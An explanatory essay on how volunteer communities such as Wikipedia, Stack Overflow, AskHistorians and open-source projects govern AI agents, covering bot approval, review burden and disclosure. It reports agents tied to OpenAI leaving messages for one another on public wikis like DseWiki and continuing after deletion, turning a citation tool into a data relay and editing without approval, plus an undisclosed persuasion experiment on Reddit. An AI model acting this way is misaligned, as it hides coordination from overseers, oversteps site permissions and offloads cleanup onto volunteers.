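# Norms for AI agents in volunteer and mutual-aid communities

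## Volunteer communities and the arrival of AI agents

A volunteer community is a group whose members produce and maintain something shared, mostly without pay. Wikipedia is the best-known example. Other communities write software, answer programming questions, discuss history or help strangers with visa applications. Their rules developed for people and for simple programs that did routine tasks. Since about 2025 they have also had to deal with AI agents, which are systems built on language models that choose and carry out a series of actions, such as posting or editing, without a person approving each one. Only some have permission to take part. Communities are still working out, often case by case, which rules agents should follow and what the people who run the agents owe to volunteers.

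### How the work gets done

Almost anyone can change a Wikipedia article. Most checking happens afterwards, when other editors review recent changes and undo what they think is wrong. Editors appoint experienced peers as administrators, who can lock pages and block accounts. Editors' reward is a better article and perhaps other editors' respect. They also write most of the rules, by arguing until enough of them agree. More than 40 editors joined the discussion that tightened the rule on AI-written text in March 2026, according to Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026).

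On Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, members vote on each other's posts. The votes count toward the poster's reputation, a score that unlocks powers over other people's posts. Under the scheme in Stack Overflow's *A Theory of Moderation* (2009), 15 points let a member flag a post for attention, 500 let them review posts from newcomers, and 2,000 let them edit any question or answer. Good contributors therefore gain the right to do more unpaid work, which spreads the checking over thousands of people. Moderators, who are also volunteers, handle what this system misses. Members elect them for life, according to *Who are the site moderators, and what is their role here?*, a help page from Stack Exchange, the company behind the site. One moderator's vote is enough to close or delete a post, and anyone who disagrees can take the matter to "meta", a side forum for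 arguing about the site itself.

AskHistorians, a forum on Reddit, leaves far more decisions to a small team. Readers ask about history, and people who know the period write long answers, which earn them upvotes and an audience that has reason to trust them. Gilbert (2026), who studies online communities and is one of the forum's moderators, explains in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* that the team removes so much because Reddit's voting favours early replies and good answers take time. The moderators delete the jokes, bare links and two-line replies that would otherwise collect the votes while someone is still writing. They also ban accounts, and their AI policy includes a way to appeal.

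An open-source project publishes its code for anyone to read, use and change. An outsider who has fixed a bug sends a pull request, which is a proposal that the project adopt the fix. The maintainers, who look after the project, read it, ask for revisions, and accept or decline it. The review is meant to catch defects, and *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) also lists spreading knowledge of the code among its aims. The contributor gets a fix in software they use and, over time, perhaps a place in the project. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (Robles and German, 2026) describes the usual path from reporting problems to writing code to becoming a maintainer. Few people get far along this path. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by Pinto and colleagues in which casual contributors were almost half of all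 contributors to popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub but made under 2% of the changes.

Peer-support groups come closest to mutual aid, in which the same people may give help at one time and receive it at another. For *Altruism as Infrastructure*, Taposhi, Anwar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 volunteers from HigherStudyAbroad, a Facebook group for Bangladeshis who want to study in another country. The group has about 226,900 members and about 30 volunteers. Admins set the guidelines and train the moderators, who read posts before they appear and screen everyone who asks to join. One moderator said that checking a membership request takes 60 to 90 seconds and that the queue sometimes passes a thousand. At that rate, a thousand requests would take 17 to 25 hours. Several volunteers had used the group as applicants and talked about sparing others the same confusion, which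 Taposhi and colleagues call altruism rather than the repayment of a debt. Only one of the 17 had left the role, so the sample leans towards people who still found it worth doing.

### One wrong date, four ways to fix it

Suppose a Wikipedia article gives 1874 as the year a bridge opened, but the book it cites gives 1847. Software could help correct this in at least four ways, and people often call all of them "AI" or "bots".

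A bot is any program that acts through an account automatically. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for what it does. Older bots follow fixed rules. For example, someone might write a script that compares the opening year in every bridge article with the year in a database and overwrites the article wherever the two differ. The operator decides once, by writing the rule, and the script applies it even where the database gives the year construction began. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, as worded in 2024, the operator is responsible for the bot's edits and must repair any damage. The policy also bars unsupervised bots, with rare exceptions, from making changes that depend on context. Even spelling corrections count as such changes, so a date-fixing script would probably struggle to get approval.

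AI agents are a newer kind of bot, and the decision sits somewhere else. Here the operator types an instruction like "find and fix factual errors in articles about bridges". The agent picks the article, looks for sources, settles on 1847, makes the edit and perhaps argues with an editor who undoes it. No person decided on this edit, or even knew that the article existed. The operator still answers for it, having chosen the goal and let the agent loose, and being the one who can stop it. (Where the operator rents the model from a company, that company may share the blame. How much is a harder question.)

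An AI-assisted contributor is a person who uses AI to prepare a contribution but decides whether to submit it. For example, an editor pastes a paragraph into a chatbot, which flags a year that looks odd. The editor checks the source book, sees that the year is 1847, and corrects the article. Because the editor decided to make the change, they are responsible for it, as they are for any other edit. Wikipedia's rule of March 2026 permits some help of this kind. Adair reported that editors may use a language model's suggestions for their own writing after reviewing them, provided the model adds no content of its own.

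The fourth possibility is a tool run by the platform. The organisation behind the site might build a date checker into the page, so that every reader sees the corrected year. That organisation made the decision and is accountable for the result. Volunteers can't block such a tool the way they block an account, but they can protest. When Wikipedia tested AI-generated summaries at the top of articles for readers who opted in, editors objected and the experiment was paused, according to Data Phoenix. Responsibility can also be split. Facebook supplies a filter called Admin Assist, but the HigherStudyAbroad moderators choose the criteria it uses to reject people and posts.

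The distinction between an agent and an assisted contributor is the easiest to blur. Someone who accepts two hundred suggestions an hour without opening a source is deciding very little, even if the account is listed as human-run. Wikipedia's editors anticipated this problem with older software. Under their bot policy, very fast semi-automated editing can count as running a bot even when a person triggers each edit.

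Research papers also define AI agents differently. *When Bots Join the Team* (2026) uses the term for any system that perceives its surroundings, makes decisions and acts on its own in a social setting. This includes simple rule-based bots, because a program with a named account becomes someone to reply to, thank or complain about, while an assistant inside a contributor's text editor is invisible to everyone else. The volunteer who receives an edit may have to guess how it was made. Rahman and colleagues point out that code reviewers rarely know how each line was produced and have to infer it from cues such as the description, the tests and how the contributor responds to questions.

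### Norms, terms of service and law

A norm is a shared expectation about how members should behave, which they enforce through approval, complaint or exclusion. Some norms are written down and many aren't. *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026) tested AI-generated replies against the norms of online health communities for recovery from opioid misuse. One such norm is not to overload a distressed person with information. *MoltNet* (2026) found something like norms on MoltBook, a social network where only AI agents post. Posts in most of its forums settled into recognisable patterns, and agents objected in words when a post broke them. This is some evidence that agents can pick up local conventions, though no volunteers' time is at stake on MoltBook.

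The company that runs a platform writes its terms of service, which are a contract with users and apply across the whole platform. Law comes from legislatures and courts. Moderators on the Reddit forum AskHistorians will delete a joke even if it breaks neither the law nor the terms of service. Zorz (2026) reported in *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* that the moderators of r/opensource, another Reddit forum, barred AI projects from their forum in October 2026. Volunteer moderators write such guidelines and argue over them mostly in the open, and the norms change as the community does, according to *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026).

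In open source, norms can differ greatly from the law. The licence gives everyone a legal right to use, modify and redistribute the code but, as Robles and German stress, no right to take part in the project or to have a change reviewed. An operator whose agent sends fifty pull requests has probably broken no law, but the maintainers have no obligation to that operator.

The plainest reason for an operator to follow the maintainers' rules is that the operator wants something only the community can give, such as a merged change or a place in an encyclopedia that people trust, and the community offers it on conditions. An operator who takes the benefit and ignores the conditions takes advantage of everyone who follows them. Each contribution also takes time from volunteers who never agreed to spend it on this operator's project. Legislators have been slow to act. At a US Senate hearing around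 the end of September 2026, members of both parties were still suggesting that AI companies should be liable for damage their agents cause. The community can undo edits and block accounts, but only after someone has noticed the problem.

One objection is that communities can have bad norms. According to Zorz, the new r/opensource rules also shut out solo maintainers and people who don't speak English. Other norms are hard for newcomers to find or are known only to long-time members. The case for a duty to follow a rule is therefore strongest when the community has written it down, outsiders can find it, and there is somewhere to challenge it. An operator who thinks such a rule is unfair can object there instead of running the agent anyway and leaving volunteers to clean up.

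### Cheap to make, slow to check

This matters mainly because agents contribute faster than people. For most of these communities' history, a patch or a long answer took an evening to write, which limited how many arrived and suggested that the sender cared. Rahman and colleagues describe code review as an implicit social contract, in which contributors make their changes easy to review and reviewers give scarce attention in return. Agents can produce the patch, a polished description and the tests in minutes, but they don't shorten review by nearly as much. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) records that the maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, wrote when they introduced their AI policy that agentic programming had removed the "natural effort-based backpressure" on low-effort contributions. Limited review capacity was the most common complaint among the documents collected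 in the paper. All nine documents by maintainers mentioned unsettled expectations about contributions, and none mentioned sheer volume.

AI World (2026) looked at a million open-source repositories and found that the share of pull requests with an AI agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. The share that maintainers rejected fell over the same period, which suggests that agents don't mostly send bad code. But maintainers have to read good changes too. Zhong and colleagues, whom Rahman and colleagues cite, compared 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. In its *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update*, GitHub acknowledged that the rapid rise in contributions had strained several communities. It now lets maintainers cap the number of open pull requests.

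Agents have been a relief for some maintainers. *AI made open source fun again* (Balter, 2026) describes a 15-year-old add-on for the publishing software WordPress whose upkeep had become a chore. Agents now do the tedious work, while Balter reads every change and makes the decisions. Review now takes minutes. This probably works because the person who starts the agents also knows the project and lives with the result.

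Problems start when a stranger runs the agent and someone else has to review its work. Robles and German found that maintainers of some projects use agents heavily themselves but refuse code from outsiders, human or AI, because directing an agent is less work for them than reviewing someone else's code. They still want bug reports, but they may lose the process by which outsiders used to become maintainers.

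### What volunteers are dealing with now

Some agents come to volunteer communities to contribute. Gizmodo reported that TomWikiAssist, which appeared on Wikipedia in early March 2026, blogged about its treatment after editors banned it. Other agents use a community's site for their own tasks. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, investigated agents it tied to OpenAI (Greig, 2026). It found unapproved edits that never went live, and others apparently meant to turn a citation tool into a relay for fetching data from elsewhere. The agents had also made millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May. From May to July, agents also edited a high school teacher's chemistry wiki nearly 30 times, using its pages to pass one another links that were useful for their own tasks (Fortune, 2026). Even that few edits can be a burden when one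 teacher maintains the site.

Gilbert reports that the AskHistorians moderators, who used to spend their time judging whether an answer showed expertise, now also have to judge whether a person wrote it. Gilbert cites estimates that about 5% of the content on Reddit and Wikipedia is AI-generated, against as much as 40% on LinkedIn, and gives volunteer moderators part of the credit. That seems plausible, but the sites differ in many other ways, and the share of AI content that stays up is weak evidence of how much the moderators had to remove. Members also accuse each other of being AI, and the accused are often real experts, people still learning English or people with disabilities. Gilbert admits that the moderators have banned real people they took for bots, and that some members withdrew after being falsely accused.

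An operator who wants to do right by such a community faces these questions, roughly in this order. Does the agent need permission before its first edit, and who can give it? What information about the agent and its operator should appear on its account? Must some contributions come from a person, however good the agent's version is? Who bears the burden of reviewing its work, and when does a flood of plausible answers justify a ban? If the agent earns reputation, what can anyone learn about it from a score designed for people? How could the agent, or many accounts run by one operator, gain points without doing anything useful? Can an agent give and receive help as a member does, or does it only appear to? When volunteers undo its work or expel it, what should the agent and its operator each do next?

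## Permission to take part: Wikipedia's rules for bots and agents

Wikipedia's editors have required approval for bots since 2002, so they had more than twenty years of practice in deciding which programs to allow before AI agents arrived. An operator who wonders whether an agent needs permission will probably find the fullest answer in Wikipedia's rules. Much of the approval procedure would suit agents, but parts of it assume a different kind of bot.

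### How a bot gets permission

The steps below follow the English-language Wikipedia's bot policy as worded in May 2024. Suppose someone wants a bot to add dates to "citation needed" tags. Editors attach these tags to claims that lack a source, and a date lets other volunteers start with the oldest tags.

The operator first creates a separate account for the bot, usually with "Bot" at the end of its name, so that anyone who sees an edit knows a program made it. The account's page lists the operator, the task, the bot's speed and schedule, and whether a person assists it. The bot may edit only while logged in to this account.

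Next, the operator files a public request for this one task. Operators should already be editors in good standing with experience in the work they want to automate. They state precisely what the bot will do and link to discussions where other editors agreed that they want it done. Agreement among three people on a little-used page may not be enough, because such agreements have often caused trouble once the wider community noticed them. Operators therefore commonly have to advertise the request to the editors it affects.

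The Bot Approvals Group then handles the request. Its members are volunteers who have written and run bots, and each joins after a week of public discussion. A member usually allows a short trial and sets its limits. During the trial, the operator watches the bot, reviews its edits and repairs any mistakes, while other editors comment on the results. The group can then approve the task, decline it or extend the trial. It sometimes approves simple, uncontroversial tasks without a trial, and it can quickly decline kinds of requests it has often refused.

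An approved bot normally receives a "flag", which hides its edits from the default list of recent changes that volunteers use to find bad edits. A human newcomer can edit at once because other people will look at the result. A flagged bot's edits get much less of that attention, which partly explains why the community checks bots so strictly before approving them.

Approval covers only the specified task, so a completely new task usually needs a new request. An editor quoted in the policy compares approval to a driving licence, which even good drivers need and which doesn't permit them to drive dangerously. Any administrator can block a bot that runs without approval or strays from its approved task. Editors who think an approval was a mistake can ask for a review, which may add conditions or revoke the approval. Operators can appeal failed requests in the same place.

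The operator, not the bot, answers messages about the bot's work. Replies have to be prompt and polite, and they have to be on Wikipedia itself because an outside site might make the person complaining register or reveal an email address. The rule that the operator must answer probably matters more for AI agents than it did for older bots. Unlike a script that fixed dates, an agent can write a courteous apology within seconds, and the editor who receives it may believe that someone has dealt with the problem when no person has read the complaint.

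### Harmless, useful and slow enough to check

To get approval, an operator has to show that the bot is harmless and useful, doesn't waste resources, follows Wikipedia's other rules, explains its edits clearly and performs only tasks that editors want.

Because its edits must be useful, a bot normally can't tidy the code behind a page if the change has no effect on readers or on the upkeep of the encyclopedia, unless the same edit also makes a more substantive change. Every edit adds a line to the page's history and may appear on the watchlists of volunteers, who then spend time looking at it even if it is correct.

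The usual limit is twenty edits a minute, unless the operator has explicit approval to go faster. Less urgent work should go more slowly, and nearly all bots should leave people time to review what they do. Bots also may not copy large parts of Wikipedia by requesting one page after another, because the site offers bulk downloads for that purpose.

Wikipedia bars bots from making unsupervised changes that depend on context, with two exceptions. The first is when the operator can show there will be no false positives, for example by preparing a complete list of changes and running the bot once. The second is when the community knowingly accepts some errors, as it does for bots that undo vandalism. The rules are stricter for content about people. A person must check the list of affected articles before a bot adds a sensitive category to any of them, because a wrong label in a biography can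 hurt someone.

### Town articles, vandalism and 2.7 million stubs

In 2002, one operator began using an early bot called Rambot to turn US census data into short Wikipedia articles. Rambot started the vast majority of Wikipedia's articles on US towns, cities and counties, which would have taken volunteers years to write by hand. But the articles were nearly identical, and some editors disliked having so many pages that read like a table turned into sentences.

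ClueBot NG looks for vandalism, such as insults typed into a biography, and undoes it. In 2010 it replaced a 2007 bot that relied on simple rules of thumb, and it uses a neural network that learned from examples. Judging whether an edit is vandalism depends on context, so the bot works under the exception for errors that the community has accepted. Editors know what it does, and anyone can restore an edit that it removed by mistake. Because it has run for so long, it is hard to argue that Wikipedia's editors object to machine learning as such.

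Lsjbot took rambot's approach much further. Its operator, the Swedish academic Sverker Johansson, had used it to create about 2.7 million articles by 2014, mostly short entries on species and places. They appeared in the Swedish, Cebuano and Waray editions, the last two serving languages of the Philippines. Supporters could point out that readers of small languages got articles on subjects that nobody was likely to write about soon. Critics asked who would maintain the articles. The Cebuano edition became one of the largest Wikipedias by article count but had very few active editors, so a mistake in the bot's data could go uncorrected for years.

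English Wikipedia requires approval for using a program to create articles on a large scale, even if the program does only part of the work. Editors never set a threshold, but nobody opposed a suggestion of 25 or 50 pages. Since 2022, most articles created this way have also had to cite at least one independent source that covers the subject in some depth. Operators may win more support if they put drafts in a work area and let people move them into the encyclopedia one at a time, but this also needs approval. These rules would apply to an AI agent that wrote articles in bulk, in addition to the newer rules on AI-generated text.

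### Why agents fit these rules badly

The procedure assumes that the operator knows in advance what the bot will do. If a bot makes 50 trial edits without a mistake, the approvals group can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 6%, by a common statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of edits). At twenty edits a minute, a 6% error rate would still mean 72 bad edits an hour. But a longer trial would narrow the range, and a script that handles one kind of tag correctly will generally go on doing so.

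The calculation only works if later edits resemble the ones in the trial. An agent told to "improve articles about bridges" might correct dates during its trial and rewrite the biography of a living engineer the week after. Fifty good date corrections are little evidence that it can rewrite a biography well. The operator may also switch to a new model, or the company that supplies the model may update it. Under the policy, small changes to a bot need no new request and larger ones need some discussion, but it is hard to say whether a new model counts as a small change or a larger one.

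The other difficulty is that an agent can cause trouble without being fast. The policy's stated reasons for holding bots to high standards are that they can edit far faster than people, that each edit gets less scrutiny, and that a malfunction can do severe damage. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes how editors argued over this after they discovered the agent of that name. The agent wrote that it had chosen its own subjects, according to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. Some editors thought the existing rule on "bot-like editing" covered it. Others replied that an agent can easily match a person's pace and volume, as this one had, and that the existing rules weren't designed to catch that.

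Both sides had a point. The rule on bot-like editing covers large or fast runs of edits that go against consensus or contain errors an attentive person wouldn't make. Whoever is making the edits has to stop, whether it is a bot, a person with a script or a careless person typing by hand. This is a sensible way to handle damage, but it applies only once someone has noticed it. The requirement for prior approval is broader. It covers every bot that edits pages, uploads files or creates accounts, at any speed, so a slow agent without approval is already breaking the rules. Wikipedia lacked a good way to notice such an agent, and a form of approval that would suit one whose operator wanted to ask.

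An operator could get around the second problem by giving the agent a narrower job. The agent might compare the opening year in each bridge article with the cited source and list the mismatches. The operator would have to check the list, even if it had 5,000 entries, rather than hand it to volunteers unchecked. A simple bot would then make the corrections in a single approved run, which fits the exception for changes prepared in advance. This gives up most of what makes the system an agent, but keeps the part that editors are likely to want.

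The policy also covers bots that carry out requests from other editors, which resemble agents that serve many users. Preferably, the bot makes the edit through the requester's account. Otherwise, it has to name the requester publicly and confirm their identity in a way that is hard to fake, and the requester needs enough skill and knowledge to judge the edit. If companies ever offer agents that edit Wikipedia on a customer's instruction, these conditions would be a good starting point because they link every edit to a named person in addition to the operator.

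### From advice to a ban on generated text

An agent's operator has to satisfy both the bot policy, which governs who or what may edit, and a second set of rules on AI-written text, which applies even when a person submits the text.

The second set took shape slowly. In December 2022, days after ChatGPT was released, an editor used it to draft an article called "Artwork title". Editors began writing a policy in 2023, but many thought a ban was too harsh because the tools were helpful. According to *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence*, the discussion deadlocked and the proposed policy ended up as an essay, which on Wikipedia is non-binding advice. Princeton researchers later estimated that about 5% of 3,000 new English articles from August 2024 were AI-generated, though in some cases the author had probably used AI only as a writing aid.

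The first firm rule, in August 2025, let administrators immediately delete pages that showed clear signs of AI output the submitter hadn't reviewed, without the usual discussion of about a week. Such signs include sentences addressed to the chatbot's user ("Here is your Wikipedia article on..."), references that don't exist and citations unrelated to the subject. One editor who reviews new drafts described being flooded with terrible ones. Ilyas Lebleu, who founded a volunteer project that cleans up AI text, called the rule a "band-aid" because less obvious cases still had to wait for the full discussion.

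A short guideline followed on 24 November 2025. Under its wording, as quoted by Willison (2025), language models can be useful, but editors should not use them to generate new articles from scratch. It did not specify how editors could use them on existing articles. Lebleu proposed a stricter version, which the community adopted on 20 March 2026. The new rule prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content, on the grounds that such text often breaks Wikipedia's core policies. Two of these policies require that readers can check every claim against a published source and that editors add no research of their own.

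The rule makes two exceptions, for basic copyediting of an editor's own writing and for translating articles from other editions into English. According to Quartz, translators need adequate knowledge of the source language, since a fluent translation can hide a serious mistake from anyone who can't read the original.

Reports differ on the vote. *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, Maiberg's original report for the news site 404 Media, gave it as 40 to 2, and Quartz repeated that figure, crediting 404 Media and The Verge. Other accounts say 44 to 2. The lower count has better support, but the difference matters little because both counts show overwhelming agreement and editors settle such discussions by weighing arguments as well as numbers.

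Lebleu had doubted that the proposal would succeed, because earlier attempts had split the community, but opinion had shifted within a few months. Lebleu explained that "cautious optimism" had turned into "genuine worry", as quoted in *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026), a column in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, The Signpost. Agents were part of that worry. Lebleu told Adair that an agent can run all day and disrupt Wikipedia on a much larger scale than a person can, even a person with AI help. Some editors wanted a stricter rule. David Lovett, who writes a newsletter about Wikipedia, liked the spirit of the rule but thought it too lenient.

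Not everyone in the wider Wikimedia movement agrees. *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* found opinion at a North American conference still widely divided, with one short talk urging the movement to "release the bots". Researchers also keep proposing new systems. The Signpost (2026) reviewed a paper proposing an AI system that would first have to go through Wikipedia's normal public discussion. The reviewer noted that the paper's summary of the community's views seemed to predate the March ban. Developers could easily make the same mistake if they build an agent based on last year's rules.

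The ban doesn't apply to other language editions, and an operator can't assume that permission in one edition carries over to another. According to Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use*, Spanish Wikipedia had already prohibited using language models to create or expand articles, but its rule lacks the English edition's detailed allowances for copyediting and translation. The English exceptions preserve some useful help, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a model only polished a paragraph or added a claim. The Spanish rule is simpler to state, but it leaves an editor less sure whether correcting grammar with AI is acceptable.

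Enforcement still depends largely on people. Since 5 December 2025 an automatic filter on English Wikipedia has looked for edits that may contain AI-generated text, and since 16 September 2026 another has looked for citations that may have come from AI. A third tool, which became standard on English Wikipedia on 24 September and on the other language editions on 8 October, warns editors who paste text that carries hidden traces of a major chatbot. The warning may well stop a newcomer who doesn't know the rule, but it does less to stop agents, which don't need to paste text from a chatbot window. Tech Newsday notes that detection is unreliable, that some people naturally write like a language model, and that generated text can survive on pages few editors watch.

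### Agents that nobody invited

All of these rules assume that someone wants to contribute to the site, but in 2026 volunteers also encountered agents with other purposes.

DseWiki is a German-language wiki about programming that is open to public edits and was largely dormant by 2026. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that OpenAI's agents used it as a message board for about two months. Independent researchers calling themselves the Nightingale collective counted more than 15,000 edits by agents. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, explains that the agents were working on a test of web research and had found that they could leave messages for one another on public wikis. Their edits had nothing to do with programming. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, and the agents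 tried to continue.

Wikipedia's speed limit would have been little help here. The 15,000 edits were spread over two months, or about 250 a day, while an approved bot making twenty edits a minute could make all 15,000 in twelve and a half hours. But 250 a day is an enormous number for a wiki that hardly anyone was editing, and all of these edits were off topic. A sensible limit depends on how many people are there to check the changes.

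OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had reported it. The company called it misalignment, meaning that the agents had failed to follow human intentions. If so, nobody at OpenAI had decided to edit DseWiki, so nobody was in a position to ask permission. Any system that relies on operators asking first has this gap. Operators therefore need to decide what an agent may do before they give it access to the web. An agent that only has to read should be unable to post, and the operator should allow posting on a particular site only after someone there has agreed.

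Researchers found traces of the same group of agents on more than twenty sites besides DseWiki, including a public directory of software packages for the Ruby programming language, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Agenten* (2026). KIberblick also cites Reuters' judgement that the behaviour wasn't hacking and was in some ways "closer to spam". That seems about right for the people who run a small wiki, since their site still worked but had filled up with messages meant for someone else.

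On 5 October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation published its findings on the agents it had tied to OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that almost all of the edits were tests in "sandboxes", practice pages that ordinary readers don't see. Only a few touched the citation tool.

The complaint about the sandbox edits is fairly weak. Under the 2024 wording of the bot policy, operators may run a very small number of tests in a sandbox without approval. That allowance is meant for people developing a bot for Wikipedia, which these agents' operator apparently wasn't doing, but a handful of such edits would have done little harm. Changing a shared tool is more serious, because other editors rely on it and no exemption for testing covers it.

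The agents may have done more damage by reading pages than by editing them. They crawled millions of pages, mostly on Wikidata, a free database of facts, and Wikimedia Commons, a collection of free images and other media. They also sent hundreds of thousands of queries to Wikidata's query service. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) reports that when this service partly failed in May, half of the outside queries timed out and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old. The agents' part in the outage is uncertain, so it is not good evidence of how much damage they did, but it does show that problems with the service affect the researchers, librarians and developers who depend on it.

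The Foundation found no sign that the agents had broken into its systems or used its sites to coordinate, but it was more troubled by how much work it took to find out. According to Greig, it was concerned that many smaller sites couldn't afford such an investigation. On Wikipedia, volunteer editors and the Foundation's security staff have to detect and undo whatever agents do. The Foundation also pointed to a 50% rise in its bandwidth use since 2024, which it had reported in 2025 and blamed on bots. That rise came before the incidents it was investigating, and companies collecting data to train AI models caused much of it.

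### Does "anyone can edit" include agents?

Wikipedia calls itself the encyclopedia that anyone can edit, and many smaller wikis make the same offer. An operator might argue that this invitation already gives an agent permission to edit. The software accepts changes from strangers, other editors can undo them, and a date is just as correct if a program enters it as if a person does. The operator could add that a site wanting to keep programs out could require every visitor to register and wait for approval. Wikipedia's bot policy gives this argument some support, because it holds people and programs to the same standard once their edits become disruptive.

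The argument still fails on Wikipedia, because the community that made the offer in the slogan also set conditions on it in the bot policy. An operator can't rely on the slogan and ignore the policy.

Many small wikis have no rule about bots, usually because they never needed one. On those wikis, whether a bot may edit depends on why the site was opened to strangers. People who let strangers edit their site rely on things that are generally true of people. Most visitors make a few changes and leave. The ones who stay tend to care about the subject, and they get tired, learn from correction and mind what others think of them. A village hall that leaves its door open for anyone who wants to sit down hasn't agreed to let a company store its stock there, and a company that did so would be abusing the offer even if it didn't break a lock.

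Open projects, however, have often gained from uses their founders never imagined. Nobody who opened Wikipedia in 2001 was thinking of a program like rambot, which wrote articles from US census data. Communities that require permission for everything new may turn away the next such program, and existing members may use the rules to protect their own habits. As early as 2023, two longtime Wikipedians, Richard Knipel and Andrew Lih, worried that the site was losing its bold spirit and resisting change by reflex. Requiring bot operators to be experienced editors also delays newcomers with excellent tools, who must first spend time editing by hand.

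But a wiki that welcomes experiments doesn't have to accept any number of edits for any purpose. It seems fair to assume that an open wiki permits a few edits if they fit its subject, the person behind them has checked them, and the account's owner will answer messages. These conditions describe a person editing with AI help, or an agent supervised so closely that there is little difference. An operator who wants the agent to choose its own edits, or to keep going without supervision, should ask first. The DseWiki case fails even this generous standard, because it involved thousands of notes about unrelated work, which would have been unwelcome from a human too.

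When nobody on a wiki answers, the operator has more reason for caution, because a wiki with no one to reply also has no one to catch the agent's mistakes. Editing a wiki that seems abandoned can still do harm: DseWiki was largely dormant, and its moderators had to come back and clean up.

If a thousand operators each write a polite message to the teacher who runs a chemistry wiki, the requests themselves become a burden. It would be kinder to let the owner state once, in a form that software can read, whether agents may read pages, leave suggestions or make edits. The Foundation made a similar minimum demand in its October statement, that nonprofit site owners should be able to identify AI systems easily and choose how those systems interact with them. Such notices would help only if operators obeyed them, and a small site has few ways to enforce them, but operators could at least no longer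 claim that nobody had said no.

### When a community designs the agent itself

Usually an outsider asks permission for something and the community accepts or refuses, but a community can also start from its own needs. Tzu-Sheng Kuo and colleagues built Botender, which they described in 2025, for groups that want an AI bot but may have no programmers. Members describe in ordinary language what the bot should do, try it out, discuss changes and run the result on their own chat server.

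Botender tests a proposed behaviour by generating short scenarios meant to expose doubts or disagreements about it. For a bot that welcomes newcomers, a scenario might involve someone who arrives upset, or who has left and rejoined three times. Members see what the bot would say and decide whether they like it. In a comparison, people found these scenarios more useful than standard test cases for spotting improvements and bringing out disagreement. Kuo and colleagues then ran the system for five days in six communities on Discord, a chat platform, where members used it to adapt bots to their needs.

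Scenarios of this kind could fill part of the gap in Wikipedia's trials. Fifty edits to bridge articles show how an agent handles bridges, but scenarios could also test it on a biography, a disputed border and an editor who angrily undoes its work. The approvals group would learn more about how the agent behaves outside its usual task, and editors might discover that they disagree about what they want from it. The evidence is thin so far. Five days is a short time, and a clumsy greeting in a chat server does less harm than a false claim in an encyclopedia. Members would also have to spend time on the design and monitor the bot afterwards, which is easier to justify for an agent they chose than for one a stranger sent.

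## Disclosure: what an agent should say about itself

A community can only give or refuse permission to an agent it knows about. Disclosure means telling the community that an account or contribution is automated. Fuller disclosure also says who operates it and for what purpose. Arguments about disclosure usually concern only a label such as "bot" or "AI", which leaves out most of what volunteers would want to know before spending time on an agent's work.

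### Five things an operator can disclose

| What to disclose | Where it belongs | Who needs it most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| That the account is automated | Account name | Everyone who reads or replies |
| Who operates it | Profile, with a way to reach that person | Volunteers with a complaint |
| Its purpose | Profile, and any request for permission | Moderators deciding whether to allow it |
| Which model it runs on | A dated log linked from the profile | People tracing a pattern of errors |
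| How far a person checked the contribution | Each post or edit | Whoever reviews that contribution |

An agent's account name should include the word "bot", as on Wikipedia, because only readers who click on the profile will see a disclosure there. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar custom on Reddit, where a user-written guide called the "Bottiquette" asks developers to put "bot" in the username. A bot should have a separate account, partly because the name is inaccurate if someone also uses the account to post by hand.

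Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Intelligence Online*, studied 13 communities and found that moderators commonly looked at a member's bio and posting history before deciding whether to remove something. An agent's profile is therefore a sensible place to identify its operator and state its purpose. The operator doesn't have to give a legal name, but somebody has to answer messages. When OpenAI's agents filled the programming wiki DseWiki with notes to one another, its moderators could probably tell that software was writing them, so a contact address would have been more useful to them than a label identifying the agents as AI.

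An agent's statement of purpose should be as specific as the tasks Wikipedia approves, so that a moderator can tell when the agent acts outside it.

Of the details an agent can disclose, the model it runs on matters least to ordinary readers. It is useful when, for example, the same invented reference appears under five accounts and volunteers want to know whether those accounts share a model. Operators switch models, so the log needs dates. Disclosing the model also carries a risk, because someone who knows it may find it easier to write text that hijacks the agent. A small forum can probably do without this disclosure.

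Operators are most likely to be vague about how an edit was checked. "Human-reviewed" could mean that someone opened the cited book and found the year 1847, or that someone glanced at the edit and thought it looked fine. Readers seem to care how much a model was involved, which a single "AI" label would hide. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) cites an experiment by Akpinar and colleagues in which readers rated research abstracts with different disclosures. They rated abstracts written by a person and edited by a model highest for clarity, and abstracts written entirely by a model lowest for quality and trust.

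### The r/changemyview experiment

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Posters who change their minds, even partly, award the commenter a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts there without telling anyone on the forum. The AI wrote all the comments, but a researcher looked at each one before it went up, so the accounts were not strictly agents.

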